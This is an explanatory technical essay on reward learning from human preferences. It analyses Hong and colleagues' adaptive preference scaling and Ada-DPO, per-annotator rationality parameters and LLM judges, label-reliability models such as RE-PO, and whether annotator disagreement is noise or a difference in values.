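Hong and colleagues explain the effect in Proposition 3.1. Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B. For any given τ, the gap that minimizes the average loss over their labels is τ times the log-odds, as with a temperature. The average loss is then τ(H(p) + ρ), which is linear in τ, so the best τ lies at one end of its range. If people disagree so much that H(p) is larger than −ρ, the loss rises with τ and the best τ is τ0; if they mostly agree, the loss falls with τ and the best τ is τmax.

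If ρ = −0.5, τ0 = 0.1 and τmax = 5, for example, the switch happens where H(p) = 0.5, which corresponds to a share of about 80%.

| Share of people who prefer A | Standard gap | Best τ | Adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| 79% | 1.32 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 5 | 7.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5 | 11.0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5 | 23.0 |

The adaptive loss shrinks the reward gap to a tenth of its standard size for contested pairs and makes it five times the standard size for clear pairs. The change is abrupt at 80% agreement, where two more percentage points make the gap about 55 times as wide.

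Hong and colleagues say τ isn't a temperature, although it divides the reward gap Δ as one does. Some calibration methods set a temperature for each example and give uncertain examples a high one, which shrinks the model's log-odds. In adaptive scaling, the clear pairs get the large τ. This is because a noise temperature determines the share p for a given reward gap, whereas here p is given and Δ/τ must equal the log-odds of p, so a larger τ means a wider gap.

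The method therefore relies even more than the standard loss on the assumption that agreement measures strength. In the earlier example of the spelling mistake (99% agreement) and the dangerous dose (60%), the standard loss makes the first reward gap 11 times as wide as the second. With the values above, the adaptive loss makes it about 570 times as wide. If noise hides a large difference in quality, the adaptive loss shrinks the reward gap further than the standard loss does.

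*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a similar problem where nearly everyone notices both kinds of error, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements equal reward gaps. Adaptive scaling would multiply both gaps by the same τmax and leave them equal. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley-Terry model also poorly predicted how strongly labellers said they preferred a response when asked directly.

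Hong and colleagues also propose a smoother variant with a quadratic term,

−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρ0τ² − τ ln 2, minimised over τ ≥ τ0.

The variant's best τ is the larger of τ0 and (ln 2 − H(p))/(2ρ0). With ρ0 = 0.1, a 70% preference gives a τ of 0.41 and a gap of 0.35, and a 90% preference gives 1.84 and 4.04. Between 79% and 81%, the gap rises only from 1.19 to 1.50. The variant needs no τmax because entropy can't be negative, so τ can't exceed ln 2/(2ρ0), which is 3.47 here.

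### The scaling factor depends only on the current gap

Proposition 3.1 averages over many people's labels for one pair, but Hong and colleagues note that the true share p isn't available in practice. During training, the algorithm has to find τ from one label and the model's current gap. They don't give a formula for this τ, but one follows from their loss.

Write u for Δ/τ. The derivative of −τ log σ(Δ/τ) with respect to τ is −log σ(u) + u(1 − σ(u)). Since log(1 − σ(u)) equals log σ(u) − u, this expression is exactly the binary entropy of σ(u). The derivative of the whole loss with respect to τ is therefore

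H(σ(Δ/τ)) + ρ.

With ρ = −0.5, it is zero when σ(Δ/τ) is about 0.80 or 0.20, so Δ/τ is about ±1.39. The best τ is therefore |Δ|/1.39, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range. For a gap of 2, this gives 1.44, the value that Newton's method reached above.

τ depends only on the size of the gap between the pair's two rewards, not on the prompt, texts or annotator. The label makes no difference either, so a pair with a gap of 5 gets a τ of 3.6 whether the model ranks it correctly or wrongly. The algorithm resets τ to 1 before each calculation, so earlier values don't carry over. If it stops Newton's method early, τ may be slightly off, but it still depends only on the gap.

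We can therefore substitute the best τ into the loss, which leaves a single curve that is the same for every pair. For gaps between −0.14 and 0.14, τ is at its lower limit and the curve bends sharply. The curve is straight from 0.14 to 6.9, with a slope of −0.20, and from −0.14 to −6.9, with a slope of −0.80. Beyond 6.9 in either direction, τ is at its upper limit and the curve bends gently, like a tempered loss with T = 5. The table compares the size of the curve's slope with that of the standard loss.

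| Reward gap | Standard loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.000 | 0.832 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| −0.5 | 0.622 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.119 |

Once the model ranks a pair correctly, the adaptive loss is less steep than the standard loss up to a gap of 1.39 and steeper beyond it. The straight lines come from the worst-case problem, where the cap keeps q, the size of the slope, between 0.20 and 0.80.

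The curve also reproduces Proposition 3.1. If a share p of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest at the gap where the slope has size 1 − p. For a 70% preference, that size is 0.30, at a gap of 0.085. For 90%, it is 0.10, at a gap of 11.0. For almost exactly 80%, it is 0.20, which is the slope's size along the whole straight line from 0.14 to 6.9. Every gap on that line is then equally good, so the best gap jumps from one end to the other as the share passes 80%.

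The quadratic variant reduces to a fixed curve in the same way. The derivative of its loss with respect to τ is H(σ(Δ/τ)) + 2ρ0τ − ln 2, so the best τ depends only on the size of the gap.

Statisticians have used this kind of equivalence for decades. A least-squares problem with an adjustable weight for each data point and a suitable penalty on the weights is often equivalent to a problem with one fixed loss that grows more slowly for outliers. The separate weights make the answer easier to compute, but they contain no information beyond the errors.

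Hong and colleagues are right that their loss makes the relation between log-odds and reward gap non-linear, but the relation is the same for every pair. The method can't detect that a particular comparison is noisy or a particular preference strong. It can only respond to a wide gap that the network has already learned, and the network learns that gap from the labels of similar pairs, as it would with the standard loss. *ResponseRank* similarly observes that the adaptivity emerges implicitly, as it does in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

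Adaptive preference scaling has a forerunner in contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent matching items similarly and other items differently. *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* (2023) uses the same construction there, with a KL cap for each item and a multiplier that becomes the item's own temperature. But each item is compared with many others, so its best temperature depends on the whole spread of their similarity scores, whereas a preference pair's scaling factor depends on only one reward gap.

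According to *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024), individual temperatures in contrastive learning need memory that grows with the dataset, and they don't carry over to new items. The paper therefore proposes a second network to predict the temperature. Adaptive preference scaling avoids both problems because it can recompute τ from the gap with one division. Still, a network that predicted the scaling factor from the texts could combine evidence from similar pairs, which computing τ from each pair's gap does not do.

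Given this equivalence, the experiments compare two shapes of loss. The method may still be good, since a fixed curve with straight stretches might train better reward models than the logistic one.

### Three simulated robots

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, three simulated robots that have to learn to move, in the PyBullet physics simulator. They labeled the pairs using the simulator's true reward instead of human judgments. Most comparisons were between single time steps, and the reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. As in Christiano and colleagues' work, training alternated between improving the policy and refitting the reward. Each run lasted three million time steps, and they repeated it with ten random seeds.

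They chose the training settings in two ways, by highest true return (the total reward that the policy collects in an episode) and by highest preference accuracy, which a developer can measure without knowing the true reward.

| Robot | Settings chosen by | Return, standard loss | Return, adaptive loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 2,724 | 2,875 | +6% |
| HalfCheetah | Accuracy | 2,621 | 2,865 | +9% |
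| Ant | Return | 2,918 | 3,177 | +9% |
| Ant | Accuracy | 2,751 | 3,009 | +9% |
| Hopper | Return | 1,325 | 1,692 | +28% |
| Hopper | Accuracy | 745 | 1,135 | +52% |

The adaptive loss did better in every comparison. It also did better when the items were segments of 25 time steps, though by smaller margins of 2% to 7% on HalfCheetah and Ant, and 16% or 29% on Hopper, depending on how the settings were chosen.

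Preference accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points throughout the table. On Hopper, with the settings chosen by return, the adaptive model was slightly less accurate (91.4% against 92.1%) but trained a much better policy. This fits the idea that the sizes of reward gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure, matter to reinforcement learning.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that the adaptive loss makes accuracy a safer guide for choosing a reward model, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the loss raises returns. On Hopper, choosing by accuracy reduced the return by 44% with the standard loss and 33% with the adaptive loss. The reductions were 4% and less than 1% on HalfCheetah, but nearly equal on Ant, at 6% and 5%. The experiments with longer segments gave mixed results. On Hopper, choosing by accuracy reduced the return by 10% with the standard loss and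 not at all with the adaptive loss, but on HalfCheetah it reduced the return by less than half a percent with the standard loss and 3% with the adaptive loss.

They also say that the RLHF literature has barely studied the mismatch between reward accuracy and policy performance. That overstates it a little, since Lambert and Calandra had already devoted *The Alignment Ceiling* to that kind of mismatch.

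The synthetic labels limit what these results can show. The item with the higher true reward always won, even if the two rewards were close, so the results don't show how the loss responds to disagreement. The p in Proposition 3.1 was always 0 or 1, values that the proposition excludes.

The search for the best return on Hopper and Ant selected τmax = 1 and ρ0 = 0.1, the lowest values tried for both parameters. With these values, the best τ is |Δ|/0.94, up to a maximum of 1. When τ equals 1, the adaptive loss has the same slope as the standard loss, so the two differ only for pairs with gaps smaller than 0.94. For those pairs, the adaptive loss is steeper when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shallower when it ranks the pair correctly.

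Hopper gives the cleanest comparison, because both methods ended up with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The 28% gain there can't come from wider gaps for clear preferences, the benefit that Hong and colleagues emphasise. If the gain comes from the loss, it must come from the near-ties, perhaps because the small network uses more of its capacity to get the order right.

On Ant, about 60% of the scaling factors reached the upper limit and about 10% reached the lower one. If the upper limit was 1, as in both Ant configurations that Hong and colleagues report, the adaptive and standard losses treated most pairs identically. They nevertheless found that the adaptive model learned wider reward gaps than the standard one for the strongest preferences. Differences in training may explain this. In the configuration with the best return, the adaptive model was trained for five passes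 over each batch of preferences at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the standard model for one pass at 0.0005.

The adaptive loss also has more settings to tune. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Hong and colleagues tried three numbers of epochs and four learning rates, which makes 12 combinations for the standard loss. The adaptive loss adds two values of τmax and three of ρ0, so a full search would cover 72. The best of 72 attempts will tend to beat the best of 12 even if the extra settings don't help. This could plausibly account for part of a 6% gain, though it seems less likely to explain all of the gain on Hopper.

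### Summaries and dialogue

For language tasks, Hong and colleagues combined their loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts, using the comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The second was answering a single query, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They compared the results with those of ordinary DPO and two other methods, IPO and SLiC-HF.

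The win rate measured how often a judge, itself a language model, preferred a model's output to that of the same model before preference training. The preprint names Claude 2 as the judge and the conference version names Claude 3, but the win rates in the one table that reports them are identical in both. The judge compared each pair of outputs in both orders, and an output won only if the judge preferred it both times.

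Ada-DPO had the highest win rate of the four methods on both tasks, and its preference accuracy was similar to that of the others. When Hong and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy instead of win rate, Ada-DPO still had a clearly higher win rate than DPO.

In the table of exact figures for dialogue, the quadratic variant won 56.0% of comparisons and DPO won 53.4%. The 2.6-point difference is about the size of the sampling error, given 800 test prompts and one random seed. Preference accuracy was 53.6% for the quadratic variant and 54.4% for DPO, both barely above chance. The quadratic variant did better on Ant, where its return was 3,117, compared with 2,918 for the standard loss and 3,177 for the main version.

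DPO multiplies its implicit reward by the KL coefficient λ, and Ada-DPO absorbs that coefficient into τ. A pair with τ = 4 therefore gets the same loss as in DPO with λ = 0.25, apart from a constant factor. In summarisation, about 40% of the scaling factors reached the upper limit, which was 4 in the best configuration. The search for the best ordinary DPO model tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

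Hong and colleagues support their claim that τ adapts to each pair by comparing it with independent measures of preference strength. On Ant, they sorted pairs into five groups by the true difference in reward, and the average τ rose from each group to the next. In the summarisation data, annotators had recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average τ rose with confidence, though only from roughly 3.0 to 3.6.

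The scaling factor tracks preference strength, but because τ is the gap divided by a constant and kept within limits, the correlation shows only that the trained model has wider gaps where annotators were more confident. Ordinary DPO might well show the same pattern, and Hong and colleagues don't report that comparison for summaries. A better test would be whether τ predicts confidence among pairs with the same gap, but it can't, because the formula above gives those pairs the same τ.

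Two examples from the summarisation task show how much the loss can stretch or compress the reward gap. In one, the rejected summary breaks down into repeating the word "obnoxiously". Ada-DPO gave this pair a τ of 4.0 and a gap of 30.4, compared with 1.13 under DPO. In the other, the two summaries are nearly identical. Ada-DPO gave that pair a τ of 0.1 and a gap of 0.031, compared with 0.385 under DPO.

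Comparing the two methods' gaps directly may be misleading, because DPO's reward normally includes λ and Ada-DPO's formula has absorbed it. Ratios avoid this problem. The airport pair's gap is about 3 times the other pair's under DPO and nearly 1,000 times under Ada-DPO. Both values of τ agree with the formula, which in the best summarisation configuration sets τ to its upper limit of 4 for any gap above 3.8 and to 0.1 for any gap below 0.09.

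### Sensitivity to the new settings

Adaptive preference scaling adds three settings that the standard loss doesn't need: τ0, τmax and ρ. Hong and colleagues kept τ0 at 0.1 for all five tasks and tuned the other two. They found that ρ mattered more, because it controls how the scaling factors are distributed, and that smaller values of ρ often worked better. For the Ant robot, the plotted returns are around 3,000 to 3,200 for every value of ρ. For summarisation, the win rates are spread across a plot scale of 20% to 50%, so a poor choice of ρ can probably lower the win rate by more than the method raises it.

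Performance often improved as smaller values of ρ moved the method closer to a constant scaling factor, which is awkward for a method meant to adapt the factor to each pair. As ρ approaches its lower limit of −ln 2, or about −0.69, the cap keeps the worst case closer to an even split. The penalty for exceeding the cap then rises, and more pairs reach τmax. With τmax = 4, a pair needs a gap of about 12 to reach τmax when ρ0 is 0.5, but only 3.8 when ρ0 is 0.1. At the lower limit of ρ, every pair has the same τ, and the method becomes a standard loss with one global temperature of τmax.

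A constant τ would therefore make a useful baseline. For a reward model, it mostly changes the units of the reward. For DPO, it amounts to a different KL coefficient, so a finer search over λ would serve the same purpose. Hong and colleagues report neither a constant-τ baseline nor a finer search, and without one it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the shape of the curve rather than the overall scale.

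### Later work

No independent replication seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues had not released their code when the conference version came out, though they promised to. The language models they tested are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the loss would behave in today's post-training.

*ResponseRank*, whose own method uses outside signals of preference strength, discusses Ada-Pref but does not test it. It recommends Ada-Pref for data that vary in confidence or difficulty but have no reliable signal of strength, and suggests that combining the two methods might help. Developers would most want a method like Ada-Pref for such data, but its scaling factor still depends only on the model's own reward differences.

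Other researchers have since adjusted DPO pair by pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) trains a reward model and uses it to set the adjustment for each pair. The reward model and the policy can differ on which pairs are clear, so the adjustment isn't a fixed function of the policy's current gap. In a task of writing film reviews with a given sentiment, the method beat DPO, IPO and β-DPO, an earlier method with an adjustable coefficient. Its lead over β-DPO was 10.5% on the lowest-quality data.

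*AdaDPO* (2026) is a different method from Ada-DPO, despite the similar name. It multiplies the coefficient on the preferred response by a ratio computed from the policy's own probabilities, adjusted for length and capped at 2. Its experiments compare it with ordinary DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method on the same set of about 60,000 pairs.

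## Annotators who differ in noise

Adaptive scaling uses only the reward gap, but many preference datasets also record who gave each label. If one annotator keeps contradicting the choices others make on similar pairs, a developer can assign that annotator a higher temperature so their labels count for less.

The usual model keeps one reward for everybody but lets the rationality parameter β = 1/T vary between people. For annotator a, the probability of picking the better response is

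p = σ(β_a Δ).

The slope of the loss then has size β_a(1 − σ(β_a Δ)). Suppose the reward model scores one response 4 units above another, and a new label favours the lower-scored one. Training on that label reduces the gap, and the slope is 0.98 if the annotator's β_a is 1 but only 0.18 if it is 0.25.

### Ratios, but no common level

Suppose two annotators judge the same kind of pair many times. One picks the better response 90% of the time and the other 75%, so their log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10. Each log-odds value equals β_a Δ, where both annotators share the same reward gap Δ, so the first annotator's β is twice the second's whether or not Δ is known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves the general result and adds that one known reward gap is enough to turn the ratios into absolute values. If Δ is 1.10 in this example, the two βs are 2 and 1.

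The common level cannot be identified without a known reward gap, for the same reason that a global temperature cannot. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the rationality parameter is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward the researcher already knows. This is true of a single annotator and of the common level, but not of the ratios between annotators.

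Money can also set the level of β. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between allocations that come with payments. The planner knows the payments, so if adding a euro to an allocation raises the log-odds that a person chooses it by 0.5, that person's β is 0.5 per euro.

Even the ratios can be estimated only if some comparisons link the annotators. If one person judges only poems and another only code, we can't tell from their choices which of them is noisier. In practice the network links them by treating some pairs as alike, so the accuracy of the estimated ratios depends on how well the network generalises.

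An annotator's β is also hard to estimate from only a few labels. If someone has given five labels, all in line with the reward model, their best-fitting β is infinite. The standard statistical remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, most strongly for people with few labels. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to per-rater corrections of a reward model's scores.

### What happens when the labels are pooled

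Suppose half the labels come from annotators with a temperature of 1 and half from annotators with a temperature of 4, and the developer ignores who gave which label.

| True gap | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 4 | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds | Single T that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 65% | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 | 2.2 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% | 96% | 3.23 | 3.1 |

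The standard loss makes the second gap 3.0 times the first and the third 5.4 times the first, but the true ratios are 4 and 10. No single temperature corrects this, because each row needs a different one. Near a tie, both groups affect the pooled log-odds, and the right temperature is 1.6. At very wide gaps, the consistent group is almost unanimous, so nearly all the dissent comes from the noisy group and the right temperature approaches 4.

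Pooling therefore compresses wide gaps more than narrow ones. It preserves the order of the responses if both groups judge the same mix of pairs, but can change the order if they don't, as the earlier example with three responses showed. Fitting a separate β for each group recovers the true gaps up to a common factor.

The noisy group's labels are still useful, because they can distinguish large gaps better than the consistent group's. At T = 1, gaps of 6 and 10 both produce nearly unanimous labels, but at T = 4 they produce shares of 82% and 92%. The amount of information a label gives about a gap can be measured by its Fisher information, which here is β²p(1 − p). Near a tie, one label from the consistent group gives as much information as 16 from the noisy group, but beyond a gap of about 4.4, a noisy label gives more. This is true only if the noisy group's errors become rarer as the gap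 widens, which doesn't happen with someone who clicks at random.

### Why it is worse to overestimate β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much it helps to estimate β instead of setting it to 1. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. The feedback could be a demonstration of a good route, a comparison of two routes, or an emergency stop partway along a route. To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues collected five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards. They then collected five pieces on an unknown reward and inferred it three times, once each with the estimated β, a β of 1 and the true β.

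They scored each attempt by its regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When people were very noisy, the estimated β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and about the same regret as the true value. When people were more consistent than the default assumed, the default did little harm.

The table gives the probability of each choice in a single comparison when the true gap is 2, which shows where this asymmetry comes from.

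| Assumed β | Correct choice | Mistaken choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Raising the assumed β from 1 to 4 makes a correct choice only 1.14 times as probable but makes a mistake about 355 times less probable. If the person makes a mistake, a learner that assumes a β of 4 will almost rule out the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a higher β makes the learner overconfident by concentrating its beliefs on fewer rewards. Another of their propositions is that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. A reward that exaggerates the gap between two routes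 gives a correct choice a higher probability than the true reward does. But the true reward still gives a correct choice a probability of at least one half, however low the assumed β, and this weaker claim is enough to explain why underestimating β is safer.

How far the advice applies to language models is less clear. Ghosal and colleagues picked from 1,000 candidate rewards, so the reward couldn't shrink to make up for a β that was too high. A neural reward model with one β for everyone can rescale its rewards this way, but rescaling can't correct errors in the ratios between annotators' βs, such as giving a careless annotator the same β as a careful one.

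The simulations also included people with systematic biases, who don't fit the model at any β. Estimating β helped with shortsighted people and with people who attend only to the most intense moments. It didn't help with over-optimistic or over-pessimistic people, whose best-fitting β varied more from one reward to another. Even where estimating β helped, knowing the exact bias was often much better.

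Finally, seven people did the grid task, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. So for comparisons, which RLHF mostly uses, the human evidence is a null result from a small study with easy questions. The method also needs people to pursue a reward chosen by the researchers, which is easier to arrange in a task about coloured squares than in one about the quality of writing.

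### Learning the reward and the βs together

Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, do not use the calibration reward. Their algorithm jointly estimates the items' utilities and each trainer's rationality from pairwise choices alone. It assumes that all trainers share the same utilities, which lets it recover the ratios between their βs. They analyse how assuming equal rationality distorts the utilities, then test the method on an action-advice task, where an agent builds its policy using the learned utilities as rewards. The joint method performed better there, but advising an agent on its next action is very different from judging essays.

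*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) had already estimated each trainer's consistency without supervision. It computes a consistency level for every situation and action, then averages these levels into one number per trainer.

The reward estimate depends on how much to trust each annotator, and that trust depends on the reward, so one way to estimate both is to alternate. The first step holds the βs fixed and trains the reward model as usual, except that each reward difference is multiplied by the annotator's β. The second step holds the reward fixed and moves each β towards the value that best predicts that annotator's choices. Setting one annotator's β to 1 removes the free scale.

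*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) alternates in this way, with a β that depends on contextual information. It also derives confidence bounds for the learned reward. A developer can then pick the response whose reward has the highest lower bound, which guards against responses that score well only because of unreliable labels.

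### Language models as judges

The same problem arises when the annotators are language models, and the experiments there are larger. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose BT-σ, which replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with σ((s_i − s_j)/σ_k), where s_i and s_j are the scores of two texts and σ_k is in effect judge k's temperature. The method fits the scores and temperatures together without human labels.

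Qian and colleagues used eight small open models as judges. Each judge compared every pair of texts in both orders and gave a probability that one was better. Averaging over the two orders removed the judge's bias towards one position. The texts were 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and six replies to each of 60 conversations. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking and human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four qualities, including coherence and fluency.

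| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, judges treated equally | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, judge temperatures fitted to human scores | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Bradley-Terry on yes-or-no choices | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| BT-σ on yes-or-no choices | 48.3 | 60.2 |

Separate temperatures add about one point in most cases and three points for yes-or-no choices about dialogue. With probabilities, though, BT-σ did slightly worse than the equal-judge model on two of the eight qualities. It still beat temperatures that Qian and colleagues had fitted to the human scores in the test data itself, which should have been a hard baseline.

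On the summaries, the learned temperatures tracked the judges' consistency more closely than their agreement with people. Qian and colleagues counted how often each judge's preferences formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They found that 1/σ_k had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with agreement with people. A judge that always prefers the longer text, for example, is consistent but may still disagree with people.

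### Test questions and label errors

Human annotators can also choose how hard to work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat β as an annotator's commitment, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full effort. The company can't see β, so it mixes in test questions with clear answers and pays a bonus to annotators who pass.

Their theory implies that the questions should have near-certain answers and resemble the rest of the work. The first requirement follows from the formula. On a set of 50 questions with a gap of 4, an annotator with a β of 1 gets about 49 right and one with a β of 0.25 gets about 37. If the gap is 0.5, the expected scores are 31 and 27, too close to tell the two annotators apart. Liu and colleagues find suitable questions by taking the pairs with the most confident predictions from an existing reward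 model. On most of the six datasets they checked, over 90% of the predictions in the most confident tenth matched the human labels.

They tried the questions on 90 annotators recruited online. Those who passed did better on the other questions than those who failed, and the difference was larger than with the usual attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". One drawback of a bonus is that annotators who understand the test can do just enough to pass. Adding more questions therefore improves the company's monitoring far more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

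In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate each annotator's reliability as the probability η that a label matches the preference the annotator would have recorded without error. If the model gives the observed choice a probability of p, the probability of the label is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). This reliability differs from a temperature because an annotator with a low η errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, whereas one with a low β errs mainly on close ones. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is equivalent to setting η to 0.95 for every annotator.

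Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first computes the probability that each label is correct. It then updates the model, using that probability to split the label's weight between the recorded choice and its opposite, and moves each annotator's η towards the average probability for their labels. If an annotator has an η of 0.9, their label is 69% likely to be correct when the model gave the recorded choice a probability of 20%, but only 8% likely when the model gave it 1%. In the 8% case, the model learns mostly from the opposite of the recorded choice.

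On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, most reliabilities ended up close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones. The tail remained whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99. Adding the method to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

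On other data with no annotator names, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one person. The Mistral model improved even more, from 28.5% to 35.5%, though it reached only about 31% with other starting values for η. Much of the method's gain may therefore come from allowing for errors in individual labels rather than from telling annotators apart.

### Noise or different values

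All these methods weight annotators by how well they fit a shared reward, and they face the same objection that people may disagree because they value different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experiences, and argues that developers should preserve this disagreement. A model with one reward can't represent it, so it treats the disagreement as noise and fits a low β to the annotator.

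Suppose eight annotators in ten prefer short answers, two prefer long ones, and all ten prefer accurate ones. Half the pairs differ in accuracy and half in length, and each annotator's labels match their own preference 90% of the time. The two dissenters agree with the majority on 90% of the accuracy pairs and 10% of the length pairs, or 50% overall. Their best-fitting β is therefore zero, the same as if they had labeled at random, and their labels are ignored even on accuracy. The standard loss still counts their labels. Short answers are preferred in 74% of the length comparisons, so it fits a reward gap of 1.05 between short and long answers. With the dissenters' β at zero, the gap rises to 2.20, the same as if all ten annotators preferred short answers.

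*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers evidence that such disagreement is often more than carelessness. It studies posts that three annotators each labelled, where they disagreed over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators also highlighted the words behind their decision. Those who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as those who chose the same one (0.59 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), and some highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the highlighting can't show whether the different thresholds come from culture or from personal quirks. Judging hatefulness also depends more on values than most comparisons of chatbot answers do.

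*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data. Examples include differing values, irrational behaviour and mixed labelling criteria. The label looks the same whichever of these affected it.

Qian and colleagues reply that BT-σ rewards internal consistency, not agreement with the majority, so a consistent minority can gain weight. Their formula only partly supports this. Suppose two judges each favour A with a probability of 73% and a third favours B with 95%. The best fit favours B and gives the first two judges an infinite temperature, which removes their influence. If the third judge favours B with only 73%, the best fit removes that judge's influence instead. The result depends on how many judges are on each side and how confident they are,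 neither of which guarantees that they are right. Qian and colleagues concede that, without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

A second reply is to measure reliability only where values shouldn't matter. Liu and colleagues want test questions with near-certain answers partly because, on an evenly split question, a thoughtful dissenter looks the same as someone clicking at random. In the example above, a test of only accuracy pairs would give all ten annotators the same β. Asking each question twice would also help, because the dissenters would repeat their answer 82% of the time, while someone clicking at random would repeat it 50% of the time.

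Annotators' backgrounds can also help separate noise from real disagreement. The Bayesian model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses them to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. It recovered the truth better than traditional methods on synthetic data with systematic disagreement. It is less able to preserve disagreement from someone whose values are unusual for their group.

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* against discarding weak judges. A judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70%, provided the developer knows to reverse the first judge's votes. On one benchmark of 174 reward models, keeping all of them and calibrating the result gave less than half the prediction loss of keeping the best five. But calibration requires examples labelled with correct answers, and a question of values may have no correct answer to calibrate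 the minority against.

A more radical alternative to a shared reward with separate βs is to give every annotator a separate reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does this in its theoretical model and fixes β at one for everyone. A careless annotator then looks like someone with mild preferences. Letting β vary as well doesn't solve this, because a person's choices determine only the product of their β and their reward. With separate rewards, even the ratios between annotators' βs can't be recovered from their choices, unless something such as a payment or a test question puts their rewards on a common scale.

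A person may also not have a single β. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent annotators were in two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. That alone doesn't rule out a stable β, since people can be consistently careless for reasons no questionnaire covers. But in PluriHarms, inconsistency also varied more between themes than between annotators, which is stronger evidence against a stable β. Someone may judge medical advice well and legal advice poorly, and an average β would then be wrong for both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead sets β for each comparison, regardless of who made it.

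## Comparisons judged unreliable one by one

A careful annotator can still misjudge a particular question. In a famous example, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Giving all these people a low β would also discount their good judgements on everything else. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues instead lower β only for the comparisons that a language model flags as possibly affected by a cognitive bias.

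The language model acts as a judge and gives each comparison a score D, its estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The score determines β:

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is the score at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that score. The reward model then trains on −log σ(βΔ). In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β falls from 0.95 at a score of 0.3 to 0.05 at a score of 0.5.

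D depends on the answer the person chose. β stays high for someone who answers the Linda question correctly, even though the question is designed to mislead, and is low for someone who answers it incorrectly.

### Simulated annotators who are mostly wrong

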